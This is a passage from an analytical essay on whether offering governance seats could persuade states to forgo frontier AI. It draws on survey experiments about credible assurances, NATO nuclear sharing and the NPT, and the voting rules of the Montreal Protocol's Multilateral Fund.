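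These surveys conflict with Quek's games less than they appear to. Paying made no difference in the games, but the sunk cost there was 2, and the later survey also found no benefit from a sunk cost of 2. Still, receivers in the games had to act on their judgment, while survey participants only had to report theirs, and it is easier to call an expensive signal convincing than to risk something on it.

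### Concessions from a distrusted state

Evidence about threats is an imperfect guide to how governments will receive offers of a seat. *Quick on the Draw* compares hostile and friendly gestures in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilisation of even a small part of an army as believable evidence of hostility, but did not regard the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If governments judge AI policy the same way, a leading state could lose more trust by cutting off foreign access to a model once than it could win back with several generous offers.

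In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public to examine how people's existing beliefs affect their reading of a costly concession. The experiments concerned Iran's 2015 agreement to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook and dismiss information that does not.

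Some of that divergence could occur without any bias. Suppose a sincere leader is twice as likely as an exploiter to make a certain concession. A government that was 50% confident of the leader's sincerity should become 67% confident after seeing it, while one that was 10% confident should rise only to 18%. Both updates are correct, yet the gap between the governments grows from 40 points to about 49. But a government that was already 90% confident should rise only to 95%. If the people who needed reassurance least moved the most, as in the Iran experiments, unbiased updating alone can't easily explain it.

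Sceptics may also differ from others on how much a concession reveals. Someone who thinks Iran could evade any limit on its programme will expect a dishonest Iran to sign as readily as an honest one, and will learn little from its signature. The same doubt applies to a veto over training runs, which could persuade even a deeply suspicious state, provided that state agrees that an exploiter would never grant it. A government that distrusts the leader is the least likely to agree, since it will suspect that the leader has already found a way round the veto. Such a government may care less about what the leader gives up than about whether it can inspect the arrangements itself.

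The Americans in these experiments judged a weaker state that had accepted limits on its own technology, whereas a forgoing state would judge a stronger one. It is hard to say which way this difference biases the result. The weaker party has more to lose from misjudging the offer, which should make it more sceptical, but also more reason to study the offer closely.

### Belief in promises of restraint

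A leading state that asks others to stand down makes a promise about what it will do once they comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested when people believe such a promise. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkaku. The Chinese leader looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses.

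Half the respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and the other half read that the United States did. Separately, some learned that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another island chain, and others learned that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Cebul and colleagues then asked whether China would still challenge the American military presence if it got the islands.

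Reading about a record of restraint raised respondents' belief in China's promise from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that China was as likely as not to keep its word. It also made them about 13% less willing to resist the demand. The improvement was modest, taking people from slight disbelief to roughly even odds and explaining only about 2% of the variation in their answers. However, the record they read about was thin, consisting of a single episode involving another country. A forgoing state that looked up the American record would find, among other things, that Muammar Gaddafi received assurances against regime change before Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Cebul and colleagues note that the United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened in 2011.

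Chinese military superiority lowered belief in the promise by about 0.2, whether or not China had a good record. This is a small-scale version of the power shift problem, with regional superiority in place of a decisive lead in AI. Superiority also raised belief in the threat by about 0.4, and on balance it made respondents less willing to resist, even though they trusted the promise less. A forgoing state that accepts a weak seat from a dominant leader may therefore be doing so out of resignation, so its acceptance is poor evidence that it found the offer credible.

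Cebul and colleagues do not expect more power always to help the stronger state. Their respondents initially thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power had plenty of room to make the threat more credible. If everyone already believed the threat, extra power would add little to its credibility and would still make the promise less credible. A state that seemed about to win the AI race outright could be in that position.

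Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, measured how much a state's reputation suffers when it breaks a promise of peace. This matters because reputational loss is one of the penalties a state can use to tie its hands. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Takei then asked them to rate, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's commitments in future.

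Learning of the broken commitment lowered average belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points, and the share of respondents who were likely to believe them by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share by 5 percentage points, a drop that chance could explain. Takei interprets this to mean that people blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances. Americans may also have welcomed a stronger Japan.

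A leading state's allies would therefore judge it most leniently, and they are also the states most likely to accept a seat from it. They might be less lenient about a breach that hurt them. Americans had nothing to lose from Japan's rearmament, whereas a country that had closed its own AI programme in return for a promise would be harmed if the leading state broke it. Even then, the penalty could be mild, since Takei's respondents still wanted to cooperate on matters of mutual concern with a country whose promises they no longer believed.

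A leader's own voters are no more dependable in punishing broken promises. Takei reports that Americans in a 2015 experiment by Levy and colleagues disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Takei and Paolino repeated the study in 2023 and could not reproduce the result.

### From respondents to governments

None of these experiments concerned AI or the offer of a governance seat. Patell and Guest cite both Cebul and colleagues and Takei when they discuss how the United States could make a promise of AI restraint believable, but that evidence concerns islands and military build-ups. It also comes from Americans, whose government is more likely to offer a seat than to be offered one, so it doesn't show how an official in Brasília or Seoul would judge an American promise.

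Cebul and colleagues argue that officials would probably respond in the same direction as the public, since officials tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. A subset of their sample chosen to resemble policymakers gave similar results. Unlike survey respondents, governments can also send inspectors, consult intelligence agencies, negotiate the text and spend months deciding. Real stakes might make them read signals more carefully, or make them too frightened to believe any.

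The historical evidence on leaders is mixed. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, an example of a reducible cost, and Nikita Khrushchev saw the report just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. But by Quek's own account, Khrushchev also learned around then that American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be close, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that costly signalling theory can't explain why they believe some and not others.

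An experiment on governance seats would have to vary separately how much the seat costs the leading state and how much its holder can block, since real offers usually combine the two. It would also have to ask participants both whether the leading state will keep its word and what the seat is worth to them. Quek asked only whether people believed the sender.

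## Nuclear sharing in NATO: consultation in place of control

The nearest historical parallel to such an experiment is the United States' attempt, from about 1957, to give its European allies a say over nuclear weapons, partly to keep them from building their own. In ten years it offered them three kinds of say, and declassified papers show fairly well how the allies and the Soviet Union reacted to each.

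West Germany was the main proliferation concern. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and France tested its first in 1960. West Germany had promised in 1954, as it prepared to join NATO, not to make any on its territory, but neither Washington nor Moscow was sure it would keep the promise. In *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, Alberque (2017) recounts President Kennedy's warning that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed states.

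*The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966), a secret paper by the director of the State Department's intelligence bureau, analysed the allies' motives. Europeans doubted that an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend them, since the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities. West Germans also had reason to fear that he would, because even a limited nuclear exchange in Central Europe would devastate their country. And the government in Bonn wanted some of the status that Britain and France had.

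A veto eases only one of these fears, because it lets its holder stop a launch but cannot make a reluctant president order one. A state that had given up frontier AI would mostly want to block actions, so a veto would probably be worth more to it than to West Germany.

### Two keys

In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to store American nuclear warheads in Europe for the alliance's use. Under the arrangement that became known as dual key, an ally owned and manned the delivery system, such as an aircraft or a missile, and the United States kept the warhead. The American president had to release the warhead to NATO's supreme commander, who was always an American, before anyone could fit it to the delivery system and arm it. The ally's crew would then deliver it. Either government could therefore prevent the use of that weapon by refusing to take part.

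American law had required the United States to keep control of its warheads since 1946. In June 1962 the Kennedy administration also began a crash programme to fit locks to those in Europe (Executive Office of the President, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). American control thus came to rest on a physical device as well as a legal rule, as control of AI chips would under proposals to build controls into them.

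The ally's key worked only on its own launchers. American units in West Germany had launchers of their own, and missiles in the United States or on American submarines needed no ally's consent. A host government could refuse the weapons, because the United States stationed them only with its agreement. It could even expel allied troops, as President de Gaulle did in March 1966 when he told the allies to remove theirs from France. But a government that relied on those troops for its defence could hardly use that power in an argument about how to fight.

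In June 1965 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, who had been briefed on the American nuclear weapons in West Germany, said he wished he could publish the numbers. The American ambassador remarked that Germany was "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation with West German chancellor Ludwig Erhard, 'Nuclear Matters'* (1965). But West Germany could not fire any of the weapons on its own authority. A year later Hughes wrote that it had some part in decisions about the dual-key weapons but very little say over when and where NATO would use nuclear weapons in a war.

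### The Multilateral Force

The Multilateral Force would have given the allies a share in weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. The United States first raised the idea in NATO in December 1960 and announced it publicly two years later. Crews from several countries would man vessels carrying American Polaris missiles, under NATO's supreme commander. Washington first talked of submarines, then switched to surface ships in February 1963. *Multibafflement*, a *Time* article from the period, put the cost of a 25-ship fleet at $500 million a year.

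The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. Time reported that in the submarine version, every other partner would have had one too. At the end of April 1963, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, Erhard's predecessor, formally accepted the requirement for American consent. According to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*, the Germans' concern was that other Europeans could veto the use of nuclear weapons on German territory.

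Eight countries took part in the Paris talks on the force. If each had a veto and, in a given crisis, an independent 90% chance of agreeing to fire, the chance that all eight would agree would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The 90% is invented, and allies in a real crisis would influence one another, but every added veto makes firing less likely. Vetoes therefore suit an agreement meant to restrain its members better than one meant to deter an enemy.

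Both the Germans and the Soviets considered how the fleet's opening rules might change. In March 1964 The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* reported that the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, had talked openly of persuading Washington to give up its special veto. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had predicted that the Germans would begin by trying to replace unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto. A seat with little power can be worth having if its holder expects the rules to loosen, and the same expectation can alarm a rival.

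Some Americans wanted the fleet because they thought the rules would never loosen. The Crimson described supporters who hinted that sharing the missiles would give Europeans "the illusion of nuclear participation" while Washington kept control. According to the argument against the seat, an insincere leader would make an offer in that spirit. The United States would still have had to pay part of the bill, however, and the offer damaged its relations with Moscow.

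France declined to join the Multilateral Force in January 1963. Britain at first supported the force but came to have strong doubts about its military value. The Labour government elected in October 1964 proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, made up mainly of British bombers and British and American submarines, with a smaller jointly manned part for the non-nuclear allies. The U.S. State Department's official history records that President Johnson told the British in December 1964 that his overwhelming interest was in making sure Germany took part fully. According to Alberque, Johnson also saw that any plan acceptable to West Germany would be anathema to Britain, and vice versa. Franz Josef Strauss, a West German party leader, joked that the British proposal had sunk the Multilateral Force when neither fleet existed.

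Erhard had also hurt the project. In 1964 he said, first privately and then publicly, that Bonn and Washington would share nuclear weapons between themselves if NATO could not agree. Johnson warned him not to try, and Erhard's statements confirmed other allies' suspicions about what Bonn wanted from the fleet. That December, Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree on the fleet.

### The Athens guidelines and the planning group

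NATO had meanwhile been developing a way to give allies a say in nuclear policy that required the United States to give up less. In May 1962 its foreign and defence ministers met in Athens and approved guidelines on nuclear weapons. According to the carefully worded communiqué, reprinted in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), the United States would continue to supply the weapons NATO's defence required, "concerting with its allies on basic plans and arrangements". New procedures would let all members "exchange information" about the role of those weapons.

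In the guidelines, which NATO kept secret, the United States and Britain declared that they intended to consult the NATO Council before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, "if time permits". The ministers expected to have time to consult after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear one, but not after an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack on Western Europe. The two governments did not promise to follow the Council's advice.

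Some people had expected more. A month earlier, *Nuclear Arms* (1962), in New Zealand's The Press, had reported that the drafts were meant to satisfy the Europeans' desire for "some measure of control" over the American weapons. Afterwards, the British defence minister told Parliament that the non-nuclear allies could now play "a full part" in forming NATO's defence policy (Hansard, 1962), but they had gained only a conditional right to be heard on the decision to fire.

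In May 1965 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, went further and proposed that four or five defence ministers study how allies could take part in nuclear planning, including plans for the American strategic forces. Hughes records that ten countries wanted to join. NATO therefore set up a Special Committee of ten and gave the important discussions to a working group of five: the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, and one more country chosen by lot. The Dutch had insisted on a place for a smaller country, by which they plainly meant the Netherlands, but Turkey was drawn. The committee could make recommendations to the NATO Council but could not make decisions.

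Consultation did require the Americans to give up some secrecy. In November 1965 McNamara told the ministers how many warheads the United States kept in Europe, by type, country and the nationality of the forces that would deliver them, and gave the numbers and yields of its strategic weapons. In February 1966 the non-nuclear members of the working group opened the meeting with questions, seeking assurance that an attack on them would bring a timely nuclear response, that nobody would fire too early, especially from their own territory, and that all the allies would share the risk of devastation as equally as possible. McNamara said afterwards that he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years.

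At its next meeting, in London in April, the group discussed tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for the battlefield. The ministers recorded that, short of general war, it was hard to say whether NATO would gain by using them first. Their statement was not binding, but it is evidence of some influence, since a country that would be the battlefield helped put that doubt on record.

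In December 1966 NATO made the arrangement permanent by creating the Nuclear Planning Group, with a standing seat for West Germany. According to NATO (1967), seven defence ministers attended the group's first meeting in Washington in April 1967 and concluded that the alliance's strategic forces and the plans for using them were adequate. The working group had reached the same conclusion about the size of the forces fourteen months earlier, so the Americans had no objection to overcome on that point.

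By then the United States had offered Bonn several degrees of influence, depending on the weapon. Bonn could not order the launch of any of these weapons by itself.

| Weapon | Could Washington stop its use? | Could Bonn stop its use? |
|---|---|---|
| American warhead for a West German launcher | Yes | Yes, by withholding the launcher |
| American warhead for an American launcher in West Germany | Yes | No, though it could object to having the weapon there |
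| Missile in the proposed fleet | Yes | Yes, if every partner had a veto |
| Missile in the United States or on an American submarine | Yes | No, though it could give its opinion in the planning group |

The stronger rights in the table cover only a small part of the American arsenal. Even a West German veto over the whole fleet would have left the United States free to fire the rest of its arsenal, so a president who meant to ignore West Germany would have lost little by granting it.

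### How the allies read the offers

West German officials understood that consultation was not control. In November 1965 von Hassel told the Special Committee that no country could leave its security entirely to other people's decisions, and that the committee was no substitute for a collective nuclear force. He said again in February 1966 that the committee alone would not satisfy Germany, but by the April meeting he no longer repeated the point. In July he agreed to leave shared ownership, which officials called the "hardware solution", out of the new group's mandate, as long as the minutes showed that ministers could still discuss it. On 26 September Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer, provided the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy.

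Hughes thought the planning group might well satisfy Bonn's remaining wishes, because it would be NATO's only inner circle. The alliance had abolished an older one, to which Germany had not belonged. But he wrote for a government that wanted the group to succeed, and he also gave other reasons for the change in Bonn's wishes. Fear of war in Europe had fallen since the early 1960s. Germans hoped for better relations with Eastern Europe, which a nuclear fleet would have spoiled. They also knew from experience that most of their allies did not want the fleet and that France would oppose it.

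In 1958 de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct NATO's nuclear strategy together, and Washington refused. In July 1965 France told the Council that it saw "no usefulness" in McNamara's committee. France is therefore a clear case of a government that wanted a share of power and turned down a seat that did not provide it. But nobody offered France a place in the planning group in exchange for giving up its bomb, so the refusal does not show what France would have demanded for doing so.

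The British had their own nuclear weapons and wanted a treaty to stop others from acquiring them. They feared that a German share in a fleet would make such a treaty impossible. Some ministers hoped to use the founding of the planning group to abandon the hardware solution formally. Hansard (1966) records a question in Parliament about the disarmament minister, who had been saying in public that consultation would make a treaty easier to reach than a collective force would. The German seat appealed to London in large part because it was weak.

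### What Moscow would accept

The Soviet Union objected to the fleet throughout. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, in December 1964 that Moscow would treat the fleet's creation as a hostile act. At first the Soviets attacked consultation too. Their draft non-proliferation treaty of September 1965 would have denied non-nuclear states the right to "participate in" the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. That December Gromyko complained that "some sort of committee" could camouflage West German access to nuclear weapons. American officials could not tell whether Moscow was really worried or wanted to divide NATO.

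The Soviet position then softened. In June 1966 Dobrynin told the Americans that Moscow was not concerned about the existing arrangements or about fuller consultation. In New York that September, Gromyko and Rusk had their negotiators draft the central articles together. The Soviets dropped the wording about participation, along with language that would have prohibited training allied crews and placing weapons on allied territory. The Americans accepted wording that ruled out anything like the Multilateral Force.

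The Soviets had strong reason to watch for a real transfer of power to West Germany, so their acceptance of the planning group is better evidence than any NATO communiqué that the seat conveyed little control. The evidence is imperfect because the Americans would have kept a veto over the proposed fleet as well, yet the Soviets resisted the fleet to the end, largely because of what it might become.

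In the treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, the nuclear states promised not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and the other states promised not to receive them. These promises restrained the United States as well as West Germany. Before the New York talks, Johnson had told Rusk to ask whether the Soviets would sign if Washington guaranteed that it would never give up its veto over firing nuclear weapons. In effect, the Americans promised a rival that their allies would never get a stronger voice than they already had, which ended von Hassel's hope of a looser rule. Two leading AI states could agree on the limits of everyone else's influence in the same way.

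At the end of 1966 the West German ambassador told Rusk that Bonn feared losing most, if not all, of its options for taking part in nuclear defence, according to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. In January 1967 the American negotiator William Foster went to Bonn to answer its questions. He explained that the treaty permitted consultation and planning, the stationing of American weapons in Europe, and allied ownership of launchers without warheads. The treaty would also cease to hold in a general war, so Bonn was giving up possession in peacetime but might still receive American warheads once a war had begun.

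Foster's answers would mean little if the Soviets read the treaty differently. The Americans reduced the allies' questions to four, wrote answers to them, and handed the paper to the Soviet negotiator on 28 April 1967. He took it without comment, and the Soviets did not raise NATO again in the negotiations. The allies had to rely on that silence, which lasted until the 2010s, when Russia began to say that NATO's nuclear sharing violated the treaty.

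### Seats on the inspectors' board

The treaty also required non-nuclear states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in Vienna in 1957 to promote and monitor civil nuclear energy. The agency's board of governors approves the inspection agreements. Italy won a seat in the 1957 and 1963 board elections, while West Germany had none. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to follow the arguments over who should sit on the board.

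In 1968 a UN conference of non-nuclear states asked the agency to review the board's membership in light of its new responsibilities. Italy proposed adding seats, and 27 states eventually sponsored a version of its plan. In September 1970 the General Conference voted by 54 to nine, with 13 abstentions, to enlarge the board from 25 members to 34, and the change took effect on 1 June 1973. The new rules reserved places for the nine countries most advanced in nuclear technology, up from five. The outgoing board chooses these members each year, but in practice these seats had been close to permanent. In September 1973 West Germany and Italy each held one.

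West Germany and Italy gained better representation on the IAEA's board in the years when they were accepting inspections. The IAEA reported in 1972 that it was still negotiating with the five non-nuclear members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, including these two. The IAEA and the five members signed an agreement in April 1973, two months before the board grew. The timing is consistent with a bargain, but Mayhew documents no explicit trade of seats for inspections. Italy justified its plan for the board by the number of newly independent states that had joined the IAEA. The Soviet bloc opposed the extra weight for Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation warned that upsetting the board's balance might discourage states from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

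Washington gave up little in the enlargement. Its share of the votes fell from one in 25 to one in 34, and no member had a veto. The seats were useful to West Germany and Italy because the board's decisions affected their power stations and laboratories, but the seats gave neither country any influence over the American arsenal.

### Why West Germany held back

The Nuclear Planning Group existed by the end of 1966, but West Germany did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened in 1968. It signed in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became its first Social Democratic chancellor, and ratified only in 1975, after Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on inspection terms. West Germany's seat in the group may have made signing easier to defend at home, but the seat changed little over this period, so the change of government and the inspection terms better explain the timing.

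American protection is a stronger explanation for Bonn's restraint over the whole period. The United States kept more than 200,000 troops in West Germany. Like the foreign base in Quek's example, the garrison combined sunk and instalment costs. It also tied American hands, because a Soviet attack would have killed many of the soldiers and made it very hard for a president to stay out. A protector that secretly meant to abandon West Germany had more to lose from the garrison than one that meant to defend it, so the garrison was evidence that the United States meant to defend it. *Major Factors Underlying British and German Positions Regarding Nuclear Weapons* (Hughes, 1965) found that Bonn's nuclear positions reflected concern about its future relations with Washington as much as its nuclear needs.

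But the United States could withdraw its troops. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from the West German case that a protector's guarantees may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave. Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016) debated this argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Both explanations depend on the presence of US troops, but they differ over whether Bonn held back because it trusted the troops to stay or because it feared they would leave.

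The events of September 1966 fit either view. Bonn was under pressure to offset the dollar cost of the American garrison, and Erhard (1966), in *Letter From Chancellor Erhard to President Johnson*, agreed that the future of the troops and the sharing of their costs were a serious concern. On 26 September, the day Erhard gave up on the hardware solution, Johnson telephoned McNamara about the payments and asked about a possible reduction of American forces in Germany, according to Discover LBJ's summary of *Telephone conversation # 10844* (1966). The summary does not connect the troops with nuclear weapons, but Erhard can hardly have felt free to reject what he was offered.

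The case counts against any simple claim that governments refuse weak seats. West Germany accepted one, valued it for the information and standing it brought, and later signed away its right to nuclear weapons. But the case does not show that the seat persuaded Bonn to trust Washington, because a costly guarantee was already doing so, and perhaps a threat was too.

West Germany also gave up fairly little. It had no weapons programme to dismantle, and it had already promised not to make nuclear weapons at home. If the state giving something up in the worked bargain lost only an option worth 3, the confidence it needs would fall from 62.5% to about 19%, and it would sign even without a seat. Japan or the larger European states might be in roughly that position over frontier AI, but China is not, and it has no American garrison to reassure it.

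## The Montreal Protocol's fund: an equal vote for states giving up a technology

West Germany received a seat without control of the weapons, and American troops probably did more than the seat to reassure it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gave poorer states a stronger role. In 1990 they agreed to give up a group of useful chemicals, and richer states agreed to pay for the change and share control of the money equally. Because the deal included no troops, it is a better test of whether a share in decisions can help persuade a state to give up a technology.

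### The bargain of 1990

The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original 1987 protocol required richer countries to cut their use of CFCs and let developing countries increase theirs for a time. Many developing countries still hesitated to ratify it. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* attributes this to the resources they would need to comply and the effect on their development. China and India stayed out, arguing that richer countries had done most of the damage and should pay for the remedy.

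China and India's size gave them leverage. The protocol allowed a developing member to use up to 0.3 kilograms of the originally controlled chemicals per person each year, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The two countries had about two billion people in 1990, so together they could have used some 600,000 tonnes a year as members, and any amount as non-members. Since 1991 the fund has helped developing countries eliminate 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted similarly, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

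The parties met in London in June 1990 and amended the treaty. The new text, in the UN Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), required richer countries to end their use of CFCs by 2000 and let developing countries follow ten years later. A new Multilateral Fund would cover poorer states' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. Richer states would pay in proportion to their UN dues, on top of their existing aid. Gallagher, in a law-review study of the 1990 changes, says the arrangement was designed to encourage wide participation. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

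The vote alone can't explain why China and India joined. The treaty also required members to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and then suppliers. The money, the ten-year delay, the trade bans and the vote came as one package, so the dates when the two countries joined don't show how much each part mattered.

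### Who controls the money

An executive committee of fourteen states runs the fund, with seven from the developing countries that qualify for help and seven from the other parties. Each group picks its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. Under the committee's terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex X*, members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of each group. When all fourteen members vote, that means at least ten votes, with at least four from each group.

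| Poorer states in favour | Richer states in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | Fails, since two-thirds of 14 means 10 votes |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails, since 3 is not a majority of the poorer states |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, one vote short of 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Passes |

No single state has a veto, but any four members of the same group can block a decision, as can any five members overall. Because of the double majority, the richer states must persuade four of the poorer ones to win a vote, rather than the three they would need under a two-thirds rule alone.

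All the parties use the same rule when they meet to set the fund's budget, where it mainly protects the donors. A May 1990 draft, published by the Ozone Secretariat, would have let a two-thirds vote alone settle the budget. The protocol now has 198 parties, and the fund has supported projects in 144 developing countries. Under the draft rule, those countries could supply the 132 votes needed without any donor's support.

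The committee writes the criteria for projects, divides the money among the agencies that carry them out, approves large projects and nominates the head of the fund's secretariat. One of those agencies, the World Bank, works under the committee's "guidance and supervision", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*. Donors may still spend up to 20% of their contributions directly on projects in countries of their choice, the Multilateral Fund explains, but the committee checks that this spending meets its criteria.

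The London meeting also applied the double majority to votes on tightening the limits for chemicals already in the treaty. Such votes had previously needed the support of parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption, so a few heavy users could have blocked them. After 1990 a heavy user needed most of the richer states on its side to block a change, and because these changes take effect without ratification, a vote could bind even the United States against its wishes. The poorer states could now stop the limits from tightening, but they could not make the donors' chemical industries shrink faster unless most of the richer states agreed.

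It is hard to tell how far any of this changed outcomes, because the parties have always preferred consensus. In July 2026 they struggled to fill a committee but again avoided a vote, which "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Negotiators presumably know what they could block and bargain accordingly. But the leading states have never lost a vote on a decision they wanted, which would be the best evidence of a seat's power.

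### If the money does not arrive

An equal vote on how to spend a fund doesn't oblige anyone to put money into it. A donor that meant to withhold money could have granted the vote and given up little. The amended treaty addressed this risk in a separate clause, which makes the poorer states' compliance "depend upon" effective finance and transfer of technology. The clause still stands in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*.

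A developing country that has taken every practicable step but still can't meet its limits because of inadequate help may notify the secretariat. The parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and until then nobody may start the procedure for punishing non-compliance against the country. This protection matters because in 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in one class of controlled chemicals, the first time they had taken such a step. The parties decide how to respond to a notification by double majority, so the donors can't impose a decision alone. But any extension of the protection beyond the meeting also needs the donors' agreement.

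The clause gave donors a reason of their own to pay, since they wanted the ozone layer to recover and risked losing the poorer states' restraint if they withheld the money. The timetable also helped, because contributions began in 1991, while the poorer states' first limits were based on their average use in 1995 to 1997. The parties also had to review by 1995 whether the money had arrived, and they could revise the schedule if it had not.

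In the worked bargain, a forgoing state gave up a programme worth 10 for benefits worth 16 and needed 62.5% confidence that the leader would keep its word. Suppose it can now stop halfway if the leader fails to pay, and by then has lost only 4. It gains 6 if the leader pays and loses 4 if the leader doesn't, so it should sign if its confidence is at least 4/(6 + 4), or 40%, which is the confidence it started with. If it would lose only 2 before finding out, it needs 25%. The state needs less confidence because it is risking less, although it has learned nothing about the leader's sincerity.

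This works well for chemicals because a factory that postpones its conversion can keep producing CFCs. A paused AI programme may lose its staff and fall behind. If the state lost 8 of the 10 through a pause, it would need 57% confidence, which is again too high for it to accept the deal. The AI equivalent of the clause would therefore have to trigger early, perhaps at the first missed payment or refused inspection, and let the state giving up the technology keep enough chips and researchers to restart.

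### What the fund paid for

By the end of 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the fund, which had approved $4.49 billion in spending and disbursed $3.90 billion. Developing countries have phased out CFCs and several other chemicals that the treaty controls. Worldwide, the parties have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Besides the fund, the trade bans contributed to this, as did the richer countries' own cuts, which pushed manufacturers to develop alternatives.

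Donors did not always pay on time. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, a 1996 note on the fund's finances, shows that $151 million, or 22% of the contributions agreed for 1991 to 1996, was still outstanding. Most of that was due in 1996, but $64.7 million was older, and forecast payments towards it were only $1.4 million. The phase-out continued despite this sizeable shortfall, so the bargain evidently didn't require every donor to pay in full and on time.

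Poorer states have also had little success using their vote to raise the total. An expert panel estimated that they would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent from earlier years. The $360 million in new contributions is 29% of the panel's lower figure. Many delegates said the sum fell short of needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

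The donors thought the panel's estimates were too high, and they could point out that about half of the $965 million agreed for the previous three years had itself been carried over. The EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* records repeated US complaints that the earlier total was excessive. Whichever side was right about the need, the recipients had little bargaining power, because blocking the $695 million would have left them with no new money.

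### The Global Environment Facility

Donors founded the Global Environment Facility (GEF) in 1991 to pay for environmental projects in developing countries, and the World Bank led it at first. Votes at the Bank depend mainly on shareholdings. Developing countries complain that this leaves them underrepresented, as Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes. They also wanted more say in the GEF, and governments restructured it in 1994. Its council now has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from former communist economies. If consensus fails, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of donors who provide 60% of the contributions.

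Both funds let the poorer states block a decision, but they treat donors differently. Three donors that together provide 41% of the GEF's money can block a decision by themselves, whereas three members of the Multilateral Fund's committee can't if everyone votes, however much they contribute.

The GEF also raises far more. Pledges to its latest round passed $4.5 billion in November 2026, according to the GEF's *Governments announce additional $200 million to GEF family of funds at COP31*. It covers climate change, biodiversity and other problems besides chemicals, so the difference doesn't show that donors pay more when their votes follow their money. But a leading AI state asked to finance most of an international body would very likely prefer the GEF's rule. Its partners would then have to worry about two or three large payers acting together.

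### What an AI bargain would need

The biggest difference from AI is that the richer states also gave up CFCs, and did so first. A poorer state in 1990 had no reason to fear that a neighbour would use a monopoly on refrigerants against it. Under most proposals for AI, the leading state would keep developing the technology it asked others to forgo. Matching the protocol exactly would require the leading state to stop or cap its own frontier training runs years before anyone else had to. This looks more like a mutual halt between Washington and Beijing than an exchange of seats for restraint.

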